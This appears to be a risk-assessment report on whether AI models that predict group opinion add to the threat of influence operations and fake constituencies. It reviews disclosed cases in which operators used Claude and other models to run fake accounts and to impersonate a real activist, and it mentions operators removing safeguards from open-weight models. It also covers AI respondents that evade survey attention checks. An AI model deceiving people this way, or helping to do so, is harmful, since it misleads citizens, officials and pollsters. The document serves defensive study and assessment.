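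Anthropic traced the Malaysian platform mentioned earlier to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which marketed it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Its operators loaded census results, electoral data and millions of voter records, and used them to target voters on race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude helped build the targeting system and the software that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X.

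The activity visible to Malaysians was much cruder than the targeting. The operators used the accounts largely to inflate engagement numbers. An operator could set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister. The operators also had Claude rewrite local reporting, which they published under invented bylines on a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and they produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician. Their dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these counts, which came from the operators' own tools and included likes and views from their own accounts.

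Voter records show where people live and, combined with a census, roughly who they are, but not what a constituency thinks about fuel subsidies. A group-response model could in principle estimate those opinions, but not for individual constituencies, because a national survey of 1,000 people would average fewer than five respondents in each.

The operators who sorted people most finely were aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile. At least four of them worked for media outlets of its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. They scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, then grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic thinks they probably did this to tailor messages to each group. They also used nearly 52,000 archived messages to compile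 psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals.

These operators also used Claude to deceive people directly. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. For the Instagram audience, they made talking avatars that looked like average Iranians, and they kept the movement's name out of the first posts so that its propaganda would pass for neutral news. This is message tuning in a broad sense. The operators themselves decided what each group would respond to, with help from a general model. Anthropic does not describe them predicting a group's answers and testing the prediction.

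### Writing as ordinary people

Other operators seem to have worked without population data. In Kenya, a single actor had Claude turn ready-made talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The actor used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic learned of the case through a tip from OpenAI, which had caught the actor returning to OpenAI's platform. The posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one social media platform.

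In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more carefully staffed operation in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It named the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" because the accounts joined a real argument about whether data centres raise household electricity bills. The operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans of varied backgrounds, and attached their comments and cartoons to genuine news stories. In a related effort they posed as US-based Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors, and wrote to a YouTuber to encourage criticism of the United States.

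Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the operators looked up what American clerks or mothers think. They attached a persona to a comment whose grievance came from the newspaper. But one of their internal reports, about Facebook, recommended combining unpaid posts with advertisements and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. An operator who can do that gets reactions from real people, so a group-response model would have to be faster, cheaper or safer to be worth using instead.

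OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign achieved meaningful breakout. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, since it depends on new data centres and would benefit if the public believed that opposition to them was a foreign plot. The finding is more believable because it goes against that interest.

Iranian operators have made their personas more elaborate. The Record (2026) reported on a network that Meta removed from Instagram in March 2026. Its invented characters included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, each with a detailed backstory. The operators used them to build relationships with American users before introducing politics.

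In September 2026 Sheera Frenkel, Eli Tan and Dustin Volz of The New York Times described campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all the work. According to a syndicated version of their article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and usually switched off the safeguards. They then used hundreds of agents to open accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, fill them with posts and coordinate the messages. US officials attributed one campaign to the Chinese state, one to the Iranian state and two to private Israeli companies. The campaigns were crude, but some officials worried that similar ones would target American voters before the November midterm elections.

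The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, posted memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. They appear to be the network of 35 accounts described in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The Combat Antisemitism Movement (2026), an advocacy group, citing Meta's report, says the personas were activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them on Instagram. Axios reports only that the operators used AI for some of the content, such as memes, so the claim that agents ran this network relies on unnamed officials.

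One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, disputes this description. The Jerusalem Post (2026) quotes its co-founder as saying that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse DeepSeek's model. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and had let agents comment on posts without much success. US officials said the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. Both sides agree that the agents controlled real social media accounts in the months before an Israeli election, and the posts both supported and opposed the prime minister.

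### Whether any operator used a group-response model

Set side by side, the cases have little in common in the data they used:

| Operation | Who ran it | Data on the target population | What AI did | How it came to light | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Company in Beijing, which denies it | Scraped social media, dossiers on individuals | Ran tailored personas, according to leaked papers | Leak | Unknown |
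| Malaysian elections | Commercial platform linked to a company in Istanbul | Census, electoral data, millions of voter records | Built targeting and account software, rewrote news | Anthropic's detection systems | Category Two |
| People in Iran | Staff of MEK-aligned media and others | Over 500 scraped channels, about 52,000 messages | Imitated an activist, supported every other stage | Anthropic's investigation | Category Two |
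| Kenyan politics | One actor, also active in marketing | None disclosed | Wrote batches of 50 posts | Tip from OpenAI | Category One |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably a private Chinese company with government clients | None disclosed | Wrote comments, edited images and work reports | OpenAI's investigation | Little engagement |
| Iranian personas in US cities | Actors in Iran, state-backed according to US officials | None disclosed | Ran the accounts (officials), made some content (Meta) | Meta and US intelligence | About 79,400 followers |
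| IntelEye | Company in Tel Aviv, which calls it research | None disclosed | Ran about 1,000 accounts | Platforms and US intelligence | Small, by its own account |

No disclosed operator is known to have used a group-response model. Operators who had information about their audience got it from official records or by scraping people's posts, then relied on their own judgement or a general chatbot.

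Two of Anthropic's surveillance cases come closer to using a group-response model than any of these. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a vendor called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The operator fed Claude about 25 posts at a time and had it estimate each author's location, politics and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating. The resulting briefings broke sentiment down by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Anthropic also mentions a classifier and a synthetic training corpus, so this operator may well have been training a model. But a classifier of this kind infers the group from what a person wrote, whereas a group-response model starts from the group and predicts an answer that nobody has given yet.

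In the other case, a Chinese-speaking operator wanted to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The operator told Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and check draft messages for dialect, military vocabulary and the psychology of the target. This was a simple use of persona prompting to test messages before sending them, and it needed no special model. It suggests that an operator who wants to forecast someone's reaction will first ask the chatbot they already use. A group-response model would therefore change what such an operator could do only if its answers were noticeably better than the chatbot's.

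No trained model appears in these cases, but the evidence that none was used is stronger in some than in others. In Malaysia and Iran, Claude helped build the systems that chose the targets, so Anthropic would probably have noticed if they had included a model that predicted survey answers. The Kenyan actor had settled the messages before opening Claude. In the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write for a local radio station, Anthropic found that most of the planning had taken place offline. If either of these two operators had consulted a group-response model beforehand, Claude would have received only the finished talking points. When agents run on private hardware, investigators can see the accounts and posts but must guess what software chose the words.

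Operators might also have ordinary reasons not to bother. Many are contractors who report numbers to clients. The Malaysian dashboards counted likes and views that the platform's own accounts had produced, and the Kenyan actor delivered posts by the batch. A contractor paid for volume has little reason to find out whether the audience agreed. Other operators seem content with a stereotype. A man in Bangladesh who automated fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, wanted stories simple enough that "even village people understand", and he seems to have seen no need to survey those readers.

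This could change quickly if a good model became free and easy to use. An assessor should look in future disclosures for survey files among an operator's data, or for prompts in which the operator asks how a list of groups would answer the same question. Either would be better evidence of demand than anything now public.

### Why most operations reached so few people

Anthropic's September 2026 account covers nine influence operations. It places one in Category One of the Breakout Scale, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four, and leaves one unrated. Even these modest ratings may be too high. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because its videos appeared on channels across several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels. Under Nimmo's definition, Category Three also requires several communities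 on each platform.

Low reach has two plausible explanations, with different implications for a new model. If the main limit is finding an audience, operators can already write more than anyone will read, and a tool that improves the writing helps them little. If investigators mostly publish the operations they caught early, the disclosed cases are a poor guide to what a finished operation could achieve, and better tools may matter more than those cases suggest.

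Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, separates production from persuasion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. A group-response model produces no messages itself, so its value to an operator would lie in making messages more persuasive. Nobody has yet shown that this works in the field, and it could only help with messages that people read.

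The best figures on the bottleneck predate the current wave of AI. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the networks had published 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. DiResta cautions against treating the effort put into an operation as evidence of its impact.

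A French case in Anthropic's account supports the same conclusion. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It often rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different national audiences, and more than 250 fake accounts promoted the articles in comments on X. Most articles attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build an audience. But LKM set up the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's account covers only disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least about five months and possibly more than a year. Tailoring the slant for each country did not bring it many readers in that time.

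Early discovery better explains some of the other cases, in which the operations never had a proper trial. The Malaysian operators registered their news site in May 2026, four months before Anthropic published its findings. The S2T platform was still a pilot, and its more than 255 synthetic accounts may have been held for later use.

The sample is skewed in other ways. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are probably more sophisticated than ordinary misuse. But it can find only operators who use Claude, and it cannot track their content once they publish it. The most careful operators may never appear in an AI company's records. OpenAI has reported that China's strategy for such operations favours running Chinese open-weight models on local machines, so even a provider that published every case it found could miss all of these operations.

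Outsiders also have less evidence to check than they used to. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and takedowns, many with data from the platforms, and could sometimes correct a platform's account of who was responsible or what the operation had achieved. In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta complains that the independent analysis that once accompanied such announcements has largely disappeared. Without it, readers can mistake a large number of accounts for evidence of an effect that nobody has measured.

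The strongest evidence that an operation can reach a large audience concerns Storm-1516, a Russian campaign of invented stories. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described their measurements to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Over about a year and a half, Warren and Linvill followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used with his name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story came out, it accounted for an average of about 8% of posts about him.

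That is a large share for a made-up story, but it measures attention, not belief, and the count would include people who mentioned a yacht to mock the story. The 11 stories were well documented and easy to track, so they may have done better than the campaign's average. Linvill argues that changing the subject can be enough, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they think.

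Storm-1516's operators used influencers who already had followers to place each story in communities that wanted to believe it, and real users passed it on. This did not depend on knowing a group's opinions in detail. The same pattern holds in Anthropic's cases, where state media had the broadest genuine reach. The Central African operation was rated Category Four because its Russian-speaking operator could air scripts every day on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that a project tracking Russia's Wagner Group says Wagner created in 2017. An established outlet does not guarantee attention for every item, however. One post that Anthropic matched to a Russian outlet's Telegram channel had roughly 2,000 views.

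Chatbots may give influence operations another way to reach an audience. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes an example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). In October 2026 a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. A reader who would have ignored the original account might trust the same claim from a search assistant. To reach people this way, an operator needs to get a story into the material that chatbots draw on, and a forecast of group opinion does not help much with that.

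The evidence favours the view that the main limit on influence operations is a shortage of willing audiences. Early discovery cannot explain the results of the 2022 Twitter networks, and it only partly explains those of the French one. A shortage of willing readers explains both. It also explains the exceptions, Storm-1516 and the radio station, which had audiences before they had any particular message. In experiments, the best models now change people's views more than expert human persuaders do, yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of this outside the studies. The difference may be that participants in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, unlike people scrolling past a stranger's post. This judgement should remain provisional because a successful operation that nobody has attributed would not be in the record.

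Operations that reach few people can still do serious harm, and for these, plausibility matters more than distribution. The activist's contacts in Iran were in danger if they confided in an impostor, however few they were. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operator whom it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, where the intended audience was the people in the room. Fake public comments work in a similar way.

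### The operator to assume as a baseline

An assessor should assume that an operator already has some data and tools. On this evidence, a moderately competent operator can obtain census figures and perhaps a voter file, scrape what politically active people write, and control a thousand or so accounts. A commercial chatbot or an open-weight model will generate fluent text in the local language and a prediction of how a given audience might react to it. With a small advertising budget, the operator can also test several versions on real people.

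Such an operator still lacks reliable information about people who don't post. Scraped channels over-represent people with strong views and the confidence to publish them, and a voter file contains no opinions. Surveys reach some of the majority who don't post, so a model trained on them could provide information that scraping would miss, if the model is accurate for the group in question. The model is most likely to help an operator with these people, so the assessor should compare its accuracy on them with that of a prompted general model.

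The value of that information depends on who holds it. The Kenyan actor, with 50 posts and no audience, would gain almost nothing from knowing that rural pensioners were evenly split on electricity prices. The producer of a daily radio programme, or someone with a roster of paid influencers, could use the same fact to decide which story to run and where. A marginal-risk assessment based only on the typical operator will therefore understate the risk from the few who already have an audience. Most of the disclosed cases look like the Kenyan one, but assessors should still evaluate at least one operator with an audience separately.

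## Judging the risk of fake constituencies

A fake constituency succeeds when an official, or anyone else reading along, takes it for a group of real citizens. That takes up to four things. The text has to sound as if people wrote it. Each supposed person has to keep the same voice and views from one message to the next. The group as a whole has to disagree as a real group would. And if someone checks, the people have to exist. A group-response model mainly helps with the spread of opinion, as this comparison with existing tools shows:

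| What makes the group believable | Where an operator can get it now | What a group-response model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Any current chatbot | Nothing, because it returns numbers |
| A consistent persona | A character description, or a real person's old posts | Little |
| A realistic spread of opinion | Published polls, or a chatbot asked for the shares | Better shares for some groups |
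| Proof that the people exist | Real sign-ups, or stolen names | Nothing |

The model is little help in building a persona because it predicts answers to one question at a time. It may correctly estimate that 30% of a group want stricter gun laws and 40% want lower taxes. But an operator who uses those two figures separately to draw each invented person's answers will create people whose opinions don't fit together, because real people's views on the two issues are correlated. A general chatbot playing a single character combines views more realistically, though it tends to make them fit too neatly.

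An accurate spread of opinion also has limited value to a forger. Suppose a regulator has received 1,000 real comments, 40% of them in favour of a proposal. If an operator adds 500 invented comments with the same 40% in favour, support stays at 40%. To raise it to 50%, the operator needs either 200 comments that are all in favour or 500 of which 70% are. Including dissenters therefore makes the operation larger, and the operator still has to misrepresent how many people in the group support the proposal. The model can only help make other details convincing, such as how strongly people feel or which related policies they support.

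### Comments to regulators

The largest known fraud of this kind did not need a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking services or charging them more. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

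Broadband companies had paid for about 8.5 million of these through a $4.2 million campaign for repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to attract real supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly every firm made up the responses, according to the attorney general's account quoted in Common Dreams (2021). On the other side, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Law&Crime reports that the attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law. Some of the marketing firms later agreed to pay penalties, according to an Associated Press story carried by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group.

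The industry campaign cost about 49 cents per comment. That money was supposed to pay for getting real people's consent, but the firms cheated by not getting it. A chatbot would not have supplied the consent, but it would have helped hide the fakes by varying their wording. The political scientist Sarah Kreps explains in Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* that repetition gave them away.

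Real comments don't resemble a survey sample either. Tech Policy Press analysed about 51,000 comments on a federal proposal to change the rules for grants in 2026 and found 94% opposed and 6% in favour. Nearly nine in ten of the supportive comments came from one organised campaign. People write to a regulator because they feel strongly or because someone has asked them to, so fake comments that matched the balance of national opinion would not look like a genuine set. It would help a forger more to know the reasons angry people give, and multiple-choice surveys record little about those reasons.

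Until recently, an operator who only wanted a high comment count had an easier method. The federal website let anyone who attached a file to a comment state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. Reporters said that the grants proposal had drawn 500,000 comments, but the true figure was about 164,000, according to Marcum and Haddad (2026) in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. When Marcum and Haddad tried the method on another proposal, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The government removed this option from the form in September 2026.

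Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that federal agencies have no legal duty to consider how many comments they receive, and that the law puts more weight on the substance of the distinct arguments. A fake crowd is therefore more likely to influence a federal rule indirectly, through news coverage and politicians, than through the agency's reading of the comments. For the agency, a fake expert with a new technical argument may be a bigger problem than 10,000 fake citizens.

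Local and state bodies are more exposed because they receive few comments. Southern California's air-quality board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, received more than 20,000 emails before it rejected a gas-appliance rule. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, agency insiders were almost certain that the emails affected the vote, which two members could have reversed by changing sides. But almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rule, a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people had joined the meeting to argue for or against the rule.

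Only five of the senders whom the agency asked to confirm their comments replied, including the three who denied writing them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The head of CiviClick says the company contacted more than half a million people, which would mean about one in 25 agreed to send a message. How the campaign used AI is also unclear.

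Similar suspicions have arisen elsewhere. A Sierra Club official pointed to a 2025 campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina that also used CiviClick, and to another campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area that used Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

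The best-documented recent case is in New Mexico, where the attorney general analysed all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* that about 60% of the comments were copies of one supportive form letter, sent from roughly 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, most of them opposed, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not written them.

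The attorney general did not say who was responsible, and some of these patterns could be innocent. An environmental group that collects comments on paper and types them up at its office would also send hundreds from one address. Nothing in the published findings points to AI. The inquiry began because people saw their own names on comments they had not written. The analysis relied on where the comments came from, so investigators did not need to ask whether the opinions were typical of New Mexicans.

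For large consultations like these, a group-response model would add almost nothing to the risk. It might matter more in a small one. If a city asks a religious minority about a planned school and receives 60 replies, officials who know the community may suspect fakes if every reply repeats the same stereotype. A model that predicts this group well could help an operator avoid the stereotype, but the fake replies would pass only if the officials don't check the names.

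### Letters to legislators

The main experiment on AI-written letters dates from 2020, when chatbots were far weaker. Kreps and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner describe it in an article for Brookings. They wrote advocacy letters on six issues, including gun control, reproductive rights and education, and gave them as examples to GPT-3, which generated hundreds more arguing from the left and the right. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random who received human-written letters and who received GPT-3's. They then counted the replies.

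Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than the human-written ones. On three of the six issues there was no difference. If roughly half the emails were AI-written, a two-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, so something about GPT-3's emails probably made some offices less likely to reply. Current models write much better, so repeating the experiment today would probably show a smaller gap or none.

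However, a reply is a poor measure of belief. An office may send a standard answer to every message, even those its staff find odd, and it may leave a moving letter unanswered because nobody had time. The experiment also tested letters one at a time. A legislator who receives a single email about guns cannot tell from it how opinion in the district divides. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about natural text, but not whether a realistic mix of opinions makes a group more convincing.

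To test that, a researcher would have to send an office a whole batch of letters. Suppose a legislator receives 80 emails about a farm bill, all opposed and equally angry. An experienced aide will suspect a campaign. If 50 are firmly opposed, 20 oppose only one clause and 10 are in favour, the same aide may take them for spontaneous mail. But an operator could get that mixture by guessing, and the aide can't tell whether the correct number of mild opponents was 20 or 30, so the extra accuracy of a group-response model would usually be wasted.

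Legislators care mainly about people who can vote for them, so their staff can also ask for an address and compare it with the electoral roll, a check that a federal agency often lacks. Fake letters that use real people's names and addresses pass this check, and the broadband industry's 2017 campaign also produced more than half a million fake letters to Congress. Staff could still find out that letters were fake by phoning a few of the supposed senders.

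### Opinion surveys

Group-response models come closest to meeting a forger's needs in surveys, because they produce survey answers. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that an AI agent can already pass as a respondent. The agent kept to an assigned demographic persona, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which pollsters include to catch careless people and bots.

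Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US election, between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. The number is small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,000 people that splits 510 to 490, an operator could reverse the lead by adding 21 fake supporters of the trailing candidate.

Westwood's agent used a general language model without special training on survey results, so this threat exists whether or not anyone releases a group-response model. Twenty-one fake respondents in a thousand are also too few for their mix of opinions to stand out, so they can all favour the same candidate as long as their other answers look ordinary.

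The mix of views among fake respondents matters more when they make up a large part of a small group. If 40 of the 100 Hindus in a survey are fake, and a chatbot gives nearly all of them the same view on immigration, a pollster who compares the results with earlier surveys may notice. An operator could use a group-response model to restore some of the disagreement that chatbots leave out. This is the most plausible way for such a model to add risk here.

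Even so, the model would need to be accurate for the group being faked, and for small religious groups it often isn't. The operator would also have to keep each fake person's answers consistent and get enough fake respondents into the survey. That is easy with online panels that anyone can join, but much harder when a pollster recruits people by writing to randomly chosen home addresses.

An assessor should still treat damage to surveys as a separate harm. Pollsters may have to spend more on recruitment, and fake answers would contaminate the data that developers need to train the next group-response model.

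### Online discussion

Conversation makes different demands, since an invented person may have to reply to strangers for weeks. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could keep a political character steady. There were eight characters, including an empathetic, motivational moderate and an aggressive, sarcastic member of the far right. Four models, all small enough to run on a good home computer, played each character in 180 threads from a Reddit debating forum. They wrote 11,520 replies, either answering the original post or arguing with the comment that the post's author had liked best.

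Another run of Qwen3-30B, one of the four models, then scored how well each reply fitted its character's style, tone and politics. The median score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and no model refused to write a reply. Scores depended more on the character than on the model. The characters also became more extreme when they had to argue with someone. The share of replies from far-left and far-right characters that counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

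No human read the replies for this study, so a high score means only that a language model detected the character specified in its prompt. People might find the same replies cartoonish. The study also didn't test whether the characters could remember anything, because each reply stood alone. But the result shows that an operator can give an invented person a stable political identity without a group-response model. Such a model could help with the drift towards extremes, since a real group contains many people who lose interest in an argument or half agree with the other side.

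An operator who wants a more lifelike character can copy a real person. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested how well 8-billion-parameter models can predict a user's next comment from the user's earlier ones. They trained the models on 3,800 users in each of three languages and tested them on 650 others. They scored each prediction by how far its meaning was from that of the real comment, on a scale from 0 (the same meaning) to 2.

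Llama 3.1 scored 0.615 in English with no training and no information about the user (lower is better). Training on other people's comments brought the score down to 0.418, and adding the user's own history lowered it only to 0.399. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from learning how people on the platform generally reply. When one user answered a news item about the hottest month on record with "LOL", the trained model came close with a remark about the Moon. But when someone joked that a pointless meeting was the story of their life, the model instead generated a reply telling the other person to be grateful for having a job.

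Schwager and colleagues warn that five to ten past posts may be enough for a convincing impersonation. Their figures support a weaker claim. An untrained model needs about five examples to match the length and tone of a typical reply, and a trained model keeps improving with up to 29. Neither can reliably predict what a particular person will say. Training improved the style in German without making the meaning more accurate, and in Luxembourgish it made the meaning less accurate, although larger models might do better.

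This inaccuracy gives little protection against invented people, because they have no real comments to compare with and a stranger will believe any reply that sounds right. It protects real people from impersonation a bit more, because a friend may notice an opinion the real person would never hold. In both cases, the operator needs old posts rather than survey data. Comment prediction is therefore a separate technology with its own risks, and a group-response model does not provide it.

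The remaining question is whether an ordinary chatbot can produce a group whose members disagree enough. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven chatbots answer 100 open-ended questions as 20 characters, described in varying detail, and measured how much the opinions differed in meaning. Most of the gain in variety came from a single sentence stating the character's job. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location often made no difference, and in three models it reduced variety. Increasing the output's randomness or asking for diverse perspectives had very little effect.

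Yao measured how many different views appeared, but did not compare them with the views of real people or measure how common each one was. Twenty simulated teachers might express every opinion that real teachers hold on phones in schools, yet ten of them might express an opinion that only 5% of real teachers share. A group-response model is meant to correct this kind of error. The correction probably wouldn't make the discussion more believable, because a reader who sees 20 comments from strangers doesn't know the true percentages.

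### The synthetic consensus argument

So far the audience has been officials, pollsters or individual readers. In the January 2026 version of their paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues consider the public as a whole. They argue that swarms of AI agents could create a "synthetic consensus", a false impression that most people agree, even across political divides. Agents would plant the same idea in many separate communities and like one another's posts. The paper presents this as a possibility, especially on platforms that reward coordinated messages, rather than an established effect. The argument has three premises.

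**People infer what is normal from what most others seem to think.** Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions based more on peer norms than on evidence. Laboratory experiments give this some support. In Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of the participants' answers followed the group. In a field experiment closer to social media, *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false "up" vote, which raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average.

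But both experiments concern small judgements with nothing at stake, and voters may hold their views on abortion or taxes more firmly. In Asch's studies, conformity also fell sharply when just one other person gave the right answer, and an apparent consensus online will seldom be unanimous because real users can reply. People also learn what others think from family, colleagues and published polls, which a swarm doesn't control. The premise is most plausible for new or obscure issues, such as a local zoning plan, on which people have no settled view and no other way to learn what others think.

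**AI agents can pass for independent people.** Several people who agree are more convincing than one when they seem to have reached the same view separately. AI agents can now vary their wording and keep their characters distinct, so copied text no longer reveals them.

The best objection is that independence involves more than wording. Agents running on the same model have similar opinions, and they become more alike when they read each other's posts. When Yao's characters answered separately, giving them full biographies increased the number of distinct opinions by 46%. When five of them talked in a group, the increase was only 15%. Accounts also need a history and real contacts, and a shared origin can expose them, as it did in New Mexico. This objection applies more to investigators than to ordinary readers, who rarely check who is behind an account.

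A group-response model is relevant only to this premise, since it could supply some of the missing disagreement. But the operator wants the public to see a majority, and an accurate model will often predict that no such majority exists. Suppose that 35% of rural voters support a policy and the operator wants it to look like 60%. The operator could use the model to estimate how much to overstate support, and perhaps which voters could most believably have changed their minds, but the 60% figure would still misrepresent the group.

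**Beliefs or policy then change.** The California vote comes closest to an example, though the emails were only one of several pressures on the board and many may have been genuine. The New York attorney general found that the 2017 comments gave "cover" to the net neutrality repeal, which suggests a different effect that doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs. Officials who had already made up their minds could point to a crowd that seemed to agree.

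Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite the strongest evidence against this premise. In 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the Russian Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that human staff were expensive and slow, and that AI removes these limits. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so opinions and turnout are not a complete test of its success. But if a few committed users saw most of the posts, the agency's difficulty was reaching anyone else, and cheaper writing alone would not have solved that.

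The argument is therefore plausible where people have few other sources, nobody checks identities and a decision is close. It lacks evidence as a prediction about national opinion, because nobody has shown all three steps happening together outside an experiment. Fake comments could also do harm without fooling anyone. If people come to believe that most online comments are fake, officials may start to ignore real ones, and a genuine campaign can be dismissed as bots. A group-response model would add little to this harm, since crude fakes do the same damage.

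### Testing whether judges believe the simulated group

None of this research compares a fake constituency built with a group-response model against one written by an ordinary chatbot. An assessor should test this directly, which is fairly inexpensive, because accuracy on survey questions doesn't show whether anyone will notice the difference.

The assessor first chooses a group whose responses the group-response model predicts better than the best general chatbot does, and an issue on which real members of the group have written their views and agreed to their use in research. The assessor then prepares three packets of about 40 statements each. The first contains the real members' statements. The second contains statements that a chatbot writes as members of the group, using any public survey tables. The third contains statements by the same chatbot, but the group-response model's predictions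 determine how many statements express each view.

The two artificial packets should have the same average length and lean equally far towards the position an operator would want to promote. If one packet is 70% in favour and the other 50%, judges may be reacting to how one-sided the first packet is. All three packets should leave out names and addresses, so that the test isolates the spread of opinion.

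The judges should be people who know what real submissions look like, such as former agency staff who have read public comments, legislative aides, survey analysts and members of the group itself, who may be the hardest to fool. Each judge estimates how likely it is that real people wrote each packet, and says how much weight they would give it in advice to a decision-maker. Since staff often work from summaries when there are thousands of comments, some judges should see only a one-page summary of each packet. Summarizing may remove the subtler differences in opinion, and any advantage from the model along with them.

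The important comparison is between the two artificial packets. If both fool the judges equally often, the chatbot already provides all the realism an operator needs, and the new model adds no risk of this kind. A small test can mislead, because even when judges have no real preference between two packets, 100 judgements will split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about one time in 20. With 400 judgements, the equivalent split is 55 to 45. The judgements should cover several groups and issues, and several versions of each packet, because one badly written packet could decide the result.

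Judges should know that some of the packets are artificial. This makes them more suspicious than a busy official would be, so the test will understate how many fakes would get through, but the comparison between the two methods is still fair. Using informed judges also avoids sending invented letters to real offices, as Kreps and Kriner did, which takes up officials' time and could affect a live decision.

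If the judges clearly find the model's packets more credible, the assessor should ask where an operator could use that advantage. An operator could benefit fully from the extra realism in an open online consultation where nobody verifies who is responding. A survey that recruits by post, or a legislator's office that rings its constituents, would screen out most of the invented people.

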